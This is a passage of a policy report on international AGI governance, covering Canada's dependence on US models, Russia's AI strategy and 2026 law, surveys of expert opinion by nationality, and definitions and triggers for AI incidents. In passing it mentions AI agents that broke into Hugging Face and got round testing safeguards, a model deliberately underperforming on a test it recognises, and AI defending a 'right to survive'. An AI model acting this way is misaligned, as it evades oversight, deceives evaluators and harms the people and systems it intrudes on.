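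Schwab and colleagues cite two sceptical views of such efforts. The think tank Chatham House expects real global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. The Hugging Face break-in may have been a mild version of such a crisis, since the UN statement mentions AI systems that got round testing safeguards. Anton Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier developers and instead govern how people use AI at home. That is more achievable, but it would leave these countries exposed to accidents in foreign laboratories.

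### Dependence on the United States

On 12 June 2026, eight days after Canada published its strategy, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government believed that users could bypass a safeguard in Fable 5. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* describes the order as the first American export control directive against an AI company. Allies got no exemption, and The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada among those affected.

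Anthropic responded by disabling the models for everyone, so Canadians lost no more than Americans did, and access was restored within weeks. But the order showed that the US government was willing to cut off a close ally without warning. Carney said countries must learn from it, build alternatives and diversify, according to Omni's *Kanada efter AI-stoppet*. Relations between Canada and the United States then worsened, and Canada pulled out of trade talks in August.

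Alternatives will take years to build. A Canadian business avoiding American models would have to depend on China or accept much weaker models from Cohere or Mistral. Moving data to Canada would not be enough. Geist points out that Canadian law often fails to protect Canadians' data wherever the servers are, and Balsillie's example shows that American law can apply to servers in Ontario.

The adoption target may make the problem worse. Open Canada's *The Human Dimension of Canada's AI Strategy* argues that Canada is seeking sovereignty through AI but risks becoming more dependent on it. If 60% of businesses adopt AI and most choose American models, another order like June's would disrupt far more of the economy than the first did.

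## Russia: national independence in AI

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions and the departure of many Western companies cut off its access to much foreign technology. President Putin has concluded from this that a country needs its own AI models, much as Carney did from the order against Anthropic. Putin also fears that a foreign model could change how Russians think, even if Russia never loses access to it.

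Putin's annual speeches at AI Journey, a Moscow conference run by Sber, are the best evidence of Russia's official position. Sber is a state-controlled bank and one of Russia's two main AI developers, so it gains when the president praises Russian models. State news agencies report the speeches, and most independent Russian outlets now work from abroad. The speeches are therefore a fair guide to policy but a poor one to what Russian officials or scientists think in private.

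### The official case

In the latest speech, on 26 November 2026, Putin said Russia must never again be in a position where someone presses a "button" and everything stops working. He said it was no less dangerous for foreigners to use software covertly in their own interests. TASS's *President Putin's key statements at AI Journey conference* also quotes him saying that a model trained on foreign values "subtly prompts these very values" to millions of people.

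The June order against Anthropic shows that the first fear is realistic. The second also has some basis, since every developer decides what its model should refuse or recommend, and China's content rules shape its chatbots' answers. But Putin's remedy is to have the Russian state check models' values, which protects the government's influence over Russians at least as much as it protects Russians from foreign influence.

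Putin also said twice that Russia must set the safety, quality and behaviour requirements for its own models, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). This would complicate any treaty that let outsiders test models. Russia could promise to apply common rules itself, but the other parties would have to trust that it did.

Putin has objected for years to rules or markets that would keep other countries behind. Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) reported him saying that the West must not have a monopoly on AI. A year later he said AI was "impossible to ban", and the education ministry quickly added the statement to a patriotic lesson for schools, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024).

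Putin does accept some limits. In the 2026 speech he called for a list of actions that AI agents may not take without a human, and for insurance against their mistakes, as Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* reports. He was worried about cyber-attacks, and said specialists were calling the previous month "black October" because so many attackers had used AI. Other governments could probably agree with Russia on limits like these more easily than on a limit to training.

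### Strong AI in the national strategy

Russian documents usually call AGI "strong" AI. The Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) set the country's AI strategy to 2030 and described strong AI as a difficult scientific problem whose solution could have negative as well as positive consequences. Putin amended the strategy by decree in February 2024, and the amended version is in force. TASS reported about 40 pages of changes, including a passage on restrictive measures by "unfriendly countries".

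According to DataGuidance's *President issues amendments to the National AI strategy*, the decree added a formal definition of strong AI. It covers AI that can perform various tasks, interact with people and adapt to changing conditions without human help. The definition doesn't require the system to match people at anything, so many of today's agents arguably meet it.

Putin used a higher standard in December 2024, when he described strong AI as technology that will surpass humans in key activities. He said a growing number of experts expected it in the foreseeable future, and that Russians had a duty to be "equal participants in the global race" to create it, according to the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024). This is a more explicit commitment to an AGI race than anything Xi has said in public. But Putin made it in a speech to developers, which doesn't show that Russia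 will fund the effort.

In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. By 2026 he was saying that even the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority, and that countries must reorganise work around it. He may well be right, but the view is also convenient for a country that is far behind. He proposed extending the strategy to 2036 and asked for a national action plan. A presidential commission created in February is to prepare the extended strategy and the plan, neither of which exists yet.

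Russia's code of AI ethics, which Sber, Yandex and others began signing in October 2021, deals with AGI more directly. It encourages developers to work together to identify how someone might create strong AI and to prevent the threats it could pose, and says the state should control the use of strong AI. The clause on strong AI is about recursive self-improvement, which few governments were discussing at the time. But the code is voluntary and excludes military AI.

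### The 2026 law

Putin signed a framework law on AI in July 2026, and its main provisions took effect on 1 September. It covers "large foundation models", defined partly by their ability to perform many intellectual tasks as well as a human, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The definition includes ordinary chatbots and does not single out dangerous systems, although its wording resembles a definition of AGI. A model needs only a billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) to qualify, and a model of that size can run on a phone.

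The law creates two privileged categories of AI model. A Russian-controlled company must do all the development of a "sovereign" model. A "national" model may use foreign components with an open-source licence, including entire models such as Alibaba's Qwen. Both kinds must process users' requests in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia and pass a check for compliance with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". In return, developers can get state support and may train on publicly available copyrighted work, apparently without paying for it.

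Foreign models remain legal, but from March 2027 the government may reserve certain uses for sovereign or national models, probably starting with state information systems. Many existing systems will have until September 2032 to switch (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*).

An earlier draft, from April, was stricter. It would have required operators to test their systems for illegal uses and federal agencies to verify the security of "trusted" models, according to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* (2026). A presidential council of legal experts complained that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. The drafters then removed the trusted models, the rules on liability and a ban on cross-border AI services. Developers of sovereign and national models must still take unspecified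 security measures, set operating rules and document their models' limits, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Denuo's list includes no duty to test for dangerous abilities or report incidents.

Natalya Kasperskaya, head of the security software company InfoWatch, accused the drafters of "fundamentally ignoring security issues" and of protecting a monopoly of Sber and Yandex. She might profit from stricter security rules, but the final text supports her complaint about security.

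### What Russian experts say

Sber executives talk about AI models much as Putin does. Alexander Vedyakhin, the bank's first deputy chief executive, told an interviewer in November 2025 that countries with their own large language models were forming a new "nuclear club". The comparison makes Sber look important, because its models would qualify Russia for membership.

Academic researchers are more interested in what AGI would be. The philosopher Dubrovsky (2021), in *Задача создания Общего искусственного интеллекта и проблема сознания*, credited Sberbank with a leading role in organising AGI research and called the problem strategically important for Russia. He thought researchers could not solve it without philosophers, because it raises unanswered questions about method and consciousness. Alekseev (2023), in *General Issues of Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed studying AGI through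 a series of Turing tests of whether a computer can understand, create or even love. These tests would reveal little about when AGI might become dangerous, because a system could automate most office work and still fail the test for love.

In *Искусственный интеллект в обществе*, the mathematician Semenov (2023) reviewed the year's public warnings about AI but presented the technology chiefly as an extension of the human person. The head of the AI centre at MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university, stressed education and responsible use in a 2025 talk, according to the centre's *Anna Abramova Speaks at the International Forum “IT-Dialogue 2025” in Saint Petersburg*. Both treat AI mainly as a tool that people control, whereas Yudkowsky worries that it may stop being one.

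Some Russians share that worry. Years before ChatGPT, Alexey Turchin, an independent researcher in Moscow, was cataloguing ways AI could cause human extinction. Among scientists abroad, the most famous is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024 to start a company devoted to building a safe superintelligence, which he thinks is within reach. He was born in the Soviet Union but emigrated as a small child, so his views are poor evidence of what Russian-trained scientists think.

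These views come from a handful of people, some of whom wrote before the current models existed. The two anonymous Russians in the 2023 study disagreed about whether cooperation was possible, and nothing published since shows which one had more support.

### Chips, specialists and Chinese models

Sergey Boyarsky, who presented the AI law to parliament, said China, the United States and Russia were the three countries in the AI race. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) gives figures that make this hard to believe. All Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, while four American companies plan to invest at least $635 billion this year. Russia's data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts for all purposes, not much more than a single American AI campus may use. Around Moscow, where most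 developers work, utilities are refusing to connect new data centres. Putin has ordered new nuclear plants to help power AI, but these take years to build.

Sanctions have blocked sales of Nvidia's leading AI chips to Russia since 2022. For a while, companies evaded the sanctions by importing servers through intermediaries, but the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that these imports fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Chinese chipmakers serve Chinese customers first. Russia's own AI accelerators, from Baikal, should arrive in about 2029 or 2030, and their design already trails Nvidia's current products.

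Russia has also lost IT specialists. The digital minister told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000, roughly a tenth of the total, had gone abroad that year, though he said most still worked for Russian companies. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024 and kept some of that business's engineers. The parent company, now called Nebius, sells AI computing to Microsoft and Meta.

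Most Russian developers make up for these shortages by starting from Chinese models. Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five Russian systems and concluded that all except Sber's GigaChat were built on Qwen. The newspaper is hostile to the Kremlin, but Yandex's documentation confirms the finding about Yandex's model. Yandex says that starting from Qwen's weights makes a full training cycle about ten times shorter. Sber trained its own model, although its developers acknowledge that DeepSeek influenced the design.

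Dependence on open models addresses Putin's concern about foreign control better than his concern about foreign values. Nobody in Beijing can remotely disable a copy of Qwen that runs in a Russian data centre. But Yandex can't easily find every preference that Alibaba's training left in the model, and a check against traditional values would probably catch only the obvious ones. Russian developers also need China to keep releasing new models, and Beijing may be considering limits on the strongest ones.

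### Military AI and BRICS

Russia prioritises military AI because it is fighting a war. The American think tank CNAS (2024) found that Russia's armed forces were concentrating on drones and on systems that analyse data and help commanders make decisions. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that Russian equipment relies on smuggled Western chips. It argues that Russia can still field lethal automated weapons in large numbers, because a drone that recognises a vehicle needs far less computing power than a frontier model. Poor access to chips has limited Russia's chances of building AGI much more than its use of AI in battle.

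In the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, Russia opposes a new binding treaty and argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. It wants to keep the subject in that forum, where any participant can block a result because decisions require consensus. Russia was not part of the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons.

Russia is more welcoming to international bodies that Western governments don't lead. At AI Journey in 2024, Putin announced an alliance of national AI associations from the BRICS countries and other interested states, and promised technical help to the Global South. In July 2025, the BRICS leaders called for AI governance centred on the UN. Putin's offer resembles Xi's, but a poor country that wants an open model can download China's Qwen without Russia's help.

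### Whether an agreement needs Russia

One reason to include Russia in talks on AGI is its nuclear arsenal. If Russian leaders believed that an American or Chinese AGI would soon be able to neutralise their nuclear weapons, they might threaten to use them first or put more of them on automatic alert. Through talks, they could at least learn what the other powers were building and what limits applied. Russia could also wreck an agreement it hadn't joined. Its intelligence services have skilled hackers, who might steal a frontier model that Russian companies could not train themselves. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so Russia's small computing capacity might not prevent it from using a stolen model.

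If an AGI treaty is enforced through the UN Security Council, Russia could veto sanctions against itself or a friendly state. States can sign a treaty without the Council's approval, but an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would normally refer serious violations to the Council.

One argument against including Russia early is that an agreement on the pace of frontier training would have little to restrain there. Each additional party also slows negotiation, and Russia has given other countries strong reasons to distrust it. In 1994 it promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, a promise it later broke. In 2023 it suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, after refusing to resume inspections. An AI agreement would also depend on inspections, and Putin already insists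 that Russia must set the requirements for its own models.

Whether Russia must take part therefore depends on the agreement. The United States and China could limit large training runs without Russia, provided they also protected their models from theft and kept the chips needed for such runs out of Russia. A rule that people must control nuclear launches, or a ban on using AI to attack power grids, would be much less useful without Russia. Talks with Russia on these measures could start early even if it stayed out of the negotiations on training.

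If the training talks left Russia out and Washington persuaded Beijing to stop publishing its strongest models, Yandex would lose the foundation for its future products under a deal that Moscow had not signed. Putin would then have good grounds for saying that his rivals had used global rules to hold Russia back, which he says he will not accept.

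## Whether expert opinion follows nationality

Yoshua Bengio in Montréal, Andrew Yao in Beijing and Connor Leahy in London have similar fears about AI, though their governments have very different policies. Aidan Gomez is Canadian, like Bengio, but thinks little of estimates of extinction risk. These examples suggest that an expert's country matters less than their profession, their employer or what they expect the technology to do. Other examples suggest the opposite. Sber executives, for instance, talk about AI much as Putin does. Larger collections of opinion are a better test, though they also have problems.

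### Public statements in the United States and China

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared public statements by prominent people in the two countries. For China, they searched for the usual Chinese term for AGI, which led them to related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They gave priority to officials, senior academics and others likely to advise the government. They followed a similar procedure for the United States, and several of the US statements come from testimony to Congress.

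People in both China and the United States worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. Fang Binxing, who helped design China's internet filters, warned in 2020 that AI systems defending a "right to survive" could end up fighting people. US Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too serious to ignore. The two countries differed mainly in what else people discussed. Chinese standards also treated content that undermines the Communist Party as a security risk, while American documents described the work of the new AI safety institute.

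This agreement is partly a result of the method. Wasil and Durgin included only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, so dismissals of the danger by someone like Yann LeCun would not appear in the results. They say they did not aim to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. If half of American experts feared extinction and only one in twenty Chinese experts did, the same search could still produce similar lists of quotations for both countries. Wasil and Durgin call the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk an influential minority, but they cannot tell how small it is.

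The sorting by country is also loose, since Bengio is listed on the American side, presumably because he was testifying to the US Senate. Still, the comparison shows that experts in both countries use the same concepts, so they could at least start discussing loss of control without first having to explain it.

### What AI researchers answer

Measuring how common a view is requires asking the same question of people who might disagree with it, and no published survey appears to do this for experts in all six jurisdictions. The closest is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round.

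AI Impacts published the latest answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, before the Hugging Face incident. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (10%), and then removed people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%.

AI Impacts asked when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047, and a year later by 2042. When the question was instead when machines could take over every *occupation*, the corresponding dates were 2116 and 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so rewording a question can move the answer by more than half a century. This makes it risky to compare an American survey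 with a Chinese one that used different words.

The series contains one clear geographical difference. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, experts with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In 2016, the median forecast was about 30 years for the Asian group and 74 for the North American group.

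This is limited evidence about nationality. A Tsinghua graduate who has worked at Google in California for 20 years counts as Asian here, along with graduates from India and Japan, while Canadians and Americans share a category. Forecasts also don't show which policies people favor, since someone who expects AGI soon might want a treaty quickly or might want their own country to develop it first.

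AI Impacts asked a question closer to governance: what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future? It told them to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". In the latest round, 34% chose faster, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

The instruction removes the usual argument that slowing down would let China win, yet respondents still split almost evenly. A treaty that resolved the rivalry between states would therefore leave a large disagreement within the profession about whether slower progress is desirable.

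Researchers take the worst outcomes seriously. In the latest survey round, the median respondent gave a 10% probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", up from 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question, about half of respondents gave at least 10% and a quarter gave at least 25%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who finished the survey was asked about such risks in two different questions, and that four different wordings produced similar results. That is a good reply to complaints about wording, but it doesn't show that the people who ignored the invitation would have agreed. However, Grace and colleagues described the survey only vaguely in their invitations and found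 that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes a serious bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Even an accurate figure wouldn't show that extinction is researchers' main concern. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, since a person can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes this year.

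### Profession, employer and view of the technology

Differences between professions are easier to find than differences between countries. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting exercise that asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events), 2% among nuclear and biological risk experts, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. The existential risk group had only 15 members, and people who already think extinction is likely have more reason to make a career of studying it.

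Despite their low figure, superforecasters do not always expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster on a later panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert predicted and nine years earlier than the public did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that experts have no track record of predicting AGI specifically, so knowing how a model works may not help them much in estimating when AGI will arrive.

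Profession also seems to affect views on how fast AI should be developed more than views on who should manage its risks. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers and 400 registered US voters who should manage risks from advanced AI. More than half of each group chose international bodies, and only about 15% of the researchers chose technology companies. The voters, however, were much keener to slow development. The researchers' answers may not be representative, because only 120 of the 8,000 invited took part. The international option also covered treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs, so people who chose it might want very different things.

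Employers' influence is harder to measure because the samples include few people from the leading companies. One of the broadest recent panels is a Delphi study by two groups at MIT, with 272 experts from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 102 of the 227 panelists who named a type of employer worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies. Only 17 of the 211 who gave a region came from Asia. These numbers are too small to usefully compare OpenAI with a university, or China with Europe. AI Impacts also thinks its own survey under-represents frontier companies, which now publish less at the conferences where it finds its respondents.

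Working for a frontier company may affect what experts are willing to give up more than what they fear. Employees of these companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," which calls on governments to prepare for a slowdown, but Bengio and Hinton, who no longer depend on such a company, have supported much stricter limits.

Researchers also disagree about the technology. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. Just over half thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 19% thought current methods were enough. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough has less reason to support emergency measures, but may still support strict rules, as Gary Marcus does.

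### Students at two Beijing universities

Good surveys of Chinese AI experts are rare, so surveys of other Chinese groups often stand in for them. For *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Many graduates of these universities will go on to run companies and ministries. The researchers recruited through online boards open only to each university's current students and paid a small sum for each response.

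Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI "will do more good than harm for society", and 7.5% disagreed. They opposed a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems by 43% to 35%, whereas about 60% of Americans in a 2023 YouGov poll supported one. Only 17% of the students thought AI could threaten the human race. Despite this optimism, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI.

These differences should not all be attributed to nationality, because the students were also younger and better educated than American adults in general and answered about a year later. A survey of students at Harvard and MIT would be a fairer comparison. The students' answers also differ from the pattern among AI researchers, where those with degrees from Asia expected human-level AI sooner. Half the students thought AI would one day be more intelligent than people, while two-thirds of American adults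 in another poll thought this at least moderately likely.

Some students may have answered guardedly because they had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. Corvino and Li say this matters most for two questions with political implications, on government regulation and on cooperation with the United States. Most students took the government's side on both, with 61% rejecting the claim that AI would develop safely without such cooperation. Fear is less likely to explain the answers about a pause, which had less to do with Chinese politics.

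### Citizens in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a better-designed international comparison, but it surveyed ordinary citizens rather than experts. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They did not cover Canada or Russia, and Germany was the only EU country.

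In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of invented proposals and ask which they prefer. Each proposal here had three features: whether it put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers varied the features independently, so they could use thousands of choices to estimate how each feature affected people's preferences. For example, if proposals with international rules win more often than those with national rules, people on average prefer international rules. The method also forces people to make trade-offs, whereas an ordinary poll lets them support both safety and innovation.

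The results for the four countries that overlap with the six jurisdictions were as follows.

| Country | Respondents | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2,029 | Safety | Governments | International |
| Germany | 2,010 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 2,012 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
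| China | 2,036 | No clear preference | Governments | National |

People in the two leading AI powers were less attracted to international rules, which Lundgren and Tallberg connect to the two countries' competitive positions. Across all seven countries, however, the preference between international and national rules was weak, with a gap of about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 between safety and innovation. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so someone who wants national rules for hiring software might still want a treaty on AGI.

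The Chinese result does not fit Chinese officials' calls for global rules. American respondents were even further from their government, since they favored safety over innovation and government authority over self-regulation by firms.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents who saw AI as risky put more weight on safety, while left-right ideology made no difference. Respondents with high incomes, good education and professional jobs cared somewhat less about safety than others, but did not differ on national or international rules. Nobody has run the experiment on experts, so applying these results to them is a guess. If experts resemble these citizens, their view of the technology will mostly determine how much safety they want, and their country may have more influence on whose rules they trust. Yao and Bengio could then agree about loss of control and still disagree about who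 should inspect a data centre in Shanghai.

### Statements that experts signed together

Two experts' signatures on the same statement are better evidence that they agree than similar quotations from each, because both have accepted the same text. Signatures are still poor evidence of how common a view is, since organisers tend to invite people who are likely to sign.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known Track II dialogue on AI safety, in which experts meet without formally representing their governments. The participants first met in England in October 2023, then in Beijing in March 2024, and later in Venice and Shanghai. Their first statement called for red lines and the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them, including all its copies. Developers would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their most advanced models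 would not cross these lines. The participants also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted measures this strict, so on these points the signatories agree with each other more than with their own governments.

Wasil and Durgin name five major signatories of the 2024 statement. Three work in China: Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua, and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI. Stuart Russell works in the United States and Bengio in Canada. None works in Britain, the EU or Russia.

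Russell, Bengio, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, so the statements are not independent samples of expert opinion. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI did not sign. On this question, the division between people who run frontier companies and people who don't is much clearer than the one between Chinese and American scientists.

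Bengio's International AI Safety Report has wider participation but commits its contributors to less. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, and participating governments nominate members of an advisory panel. China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Ukraine take part, but Russia does not. The United States backed the first edition in January 2025 but not the second, although American researchers helped to write it. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to manage them. It deliberately recommends no policies, so experts who want a ban and experts who want faster development can both contribute without giving up their positions.

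Senator Bernie Sanders assembled a smaller group at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, describes how Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined by video to discuss runaway AI with Max Tegmark and the computer scientist David Krueger. Xue advises the Chinese government, so Beijing presumably did not object to his taking part. But all four panelists were very unlikely to defend an AI race, and no frontier company was on the panel. Wong proposes that the US and Chinese governments go further and set up a joint committee to maintain a common list of warning signs in AI models.

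Russia's absence from most of these efforts may reflect the war in Ukraine as much as Russian opinion. Since 2022, Western organisers have been reluctant to invite people from Russian state institutions, and a Russian scientist who signed an American campaign's statement could get into trouble at home. Alexey Turchin's work shows that there is concern about extinction in Moscow.

In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio, who want superintelligence banned for now, co-wrote a paper with a group that included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The two had found something to agree on with senior figures at companies that are trying to build very powerful AI. Classified by workplace, these four would be two Canadians and two Americans, but all of them were born in Europe. Hinton and Clark come from England, Bengio from France and Pachocki from Poland.

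## What counts as AGI and as a dangerous incident

The United States and China have yet to agree on a name for their AI talks. The White House calls them the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun calls them the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. Using different names for the talks does little harm, but an agreement could fail if the two sides give different meanings to a term that triggers a duty.

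Suppose the United States and China each promised to tell the other within a day if a superintelligence escaped its developer's control. American officials now use that word for AI in general, so they might report every agent that broke into someone else's server. Chinese officials who think of superintelligence as something beyond AGI would conclude that none existed and report nothing. After a year the United States might have sent a dozen reports and received none. Members of Congress would call this cheating, although China had kept the promise as it understood it. Inspectors couldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides would disagree only about what to call the incidents.

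### Official terms

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" and that he hoped other countries would adopt his term, "super intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. His order of 29 September binds only the executive branch. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* says the order leaves existing contracts, regulations and statutes unchanged. It gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a legal definition, which Congress would have to pass.

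*15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, an American statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". This definition covers spam filters but arguably excludes the Millennium Project's superintelligence, which develops its own goals.

Chinese usage distinguishes AGI from superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) introduces an interview with Zeng Yi by describing companies that are racing to build AGI and "even aiming" for superintelligence. The safety researcher jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence (*Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

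Translation adds another difficulty. In mid-November the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival in a *zhineng baofa*. The phrase can mean an "intelligence explosion", the usual English term for runaway self-improvement, but some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". The warning about survival is clear under either reading, but how sudden the change would be is less clear.

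The table compares the terms closest to AGI in each jurisdiction's official documents.

| Jurisdiction | Term | What it covers | Duties attached to the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Super intelligence | For now, the same systems as "AI" | None for developers; agencies must use the term |
| China | *Tongyong rengong zhineng* | AGI or general-purpose AI, depending on the reader | None |
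| European Union | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Models presumed dangerous above 10^25 training operations, or designated by the Commission | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| United Kingdom | No term in law | A backbencher's bill would define superintelligence by its power to overcome human authorities | None |
| Canada | Generative AI | Systems that produce content such as text or images | None; guidance only |
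| Russia | Strong AI | Systems that do various tasks, interact with people and adapt without human help | None |

An agent that can do a day's office work alone would count as "super intelligence" in Washington and probably as "strong AI" under Russia's 2024 definition. It would not meet Putin's later description, which requires strong AI to surpass people in key activities. In the EU, its classification would depend mainly on how much computation went into the underlying model. The EU's term is the only one in the table that creates duties for developers, and it does not address whether a machine is generally intelligent.

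Governments also disagree about which events are dangerous. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, puts political security at the centre of AI risk. He worries about deepfake videos and synthetic audio that make false claims about senior officials. Beijing could treat a fake video of a Chinese leader that reached millions of phones as an emergency, while American officials might regard it as protected satire. If the two countries' incident channel covered such cases, Beijing could use it to ask Washington to suppress speech. Limiting the channel to intrusions, weapons and loss of control would avoid most of that problem.

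### Choosing a trigger

Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply early, but the same threshold can trigger different rules. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, their bills would also pause systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is working, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. In the European Union, a developer that exceeds the same threshold has to notify the Commission and manage the risks. A compute threshold also misses small models that become capable by training on a stronger model's answers.

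Testing what a model can do comes closer to measuring what people fear. The American order of June 2026 provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. The United States has good reasons to keep such tests secret, since developers could train models to pass them and enemies might learn from the questions, but China is unlikely to accept a limit based on a test it can't see.

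Test results also vary by chance. Suppose a treaty restricted any model that completed a simulated network attack in at least five of ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model with a true success rate of 30% would be restricted about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would escape restriction about 17% of the time. More attempts would reduce these errors, but they wouldn't help with a model that recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

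A trigger based on autonomy would depend on how long an agent works without human approval and what it can access. This would cover internal agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, even if the company never meant to sell them. But autonomy depends on the set-up as well as the model. The same model is much less autonomous if an employee approves every command. A company could avoid the trigger by having someone click "approve" thousands of times a day without reading anything, and an inspector would need detailed logs to notice.

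Governments that respond to actual incidents don't have to predict which models are dangerous, but the harm may have happened by the time they act, and someone has to discover it. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* points out that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them. Incidents also vary widely. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists a $25.6 million scam, explicit deepfakes and the accidental deletion of a company's code among recent harms. Few of these require governments to contact each other, but Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria for deciding which ones do.

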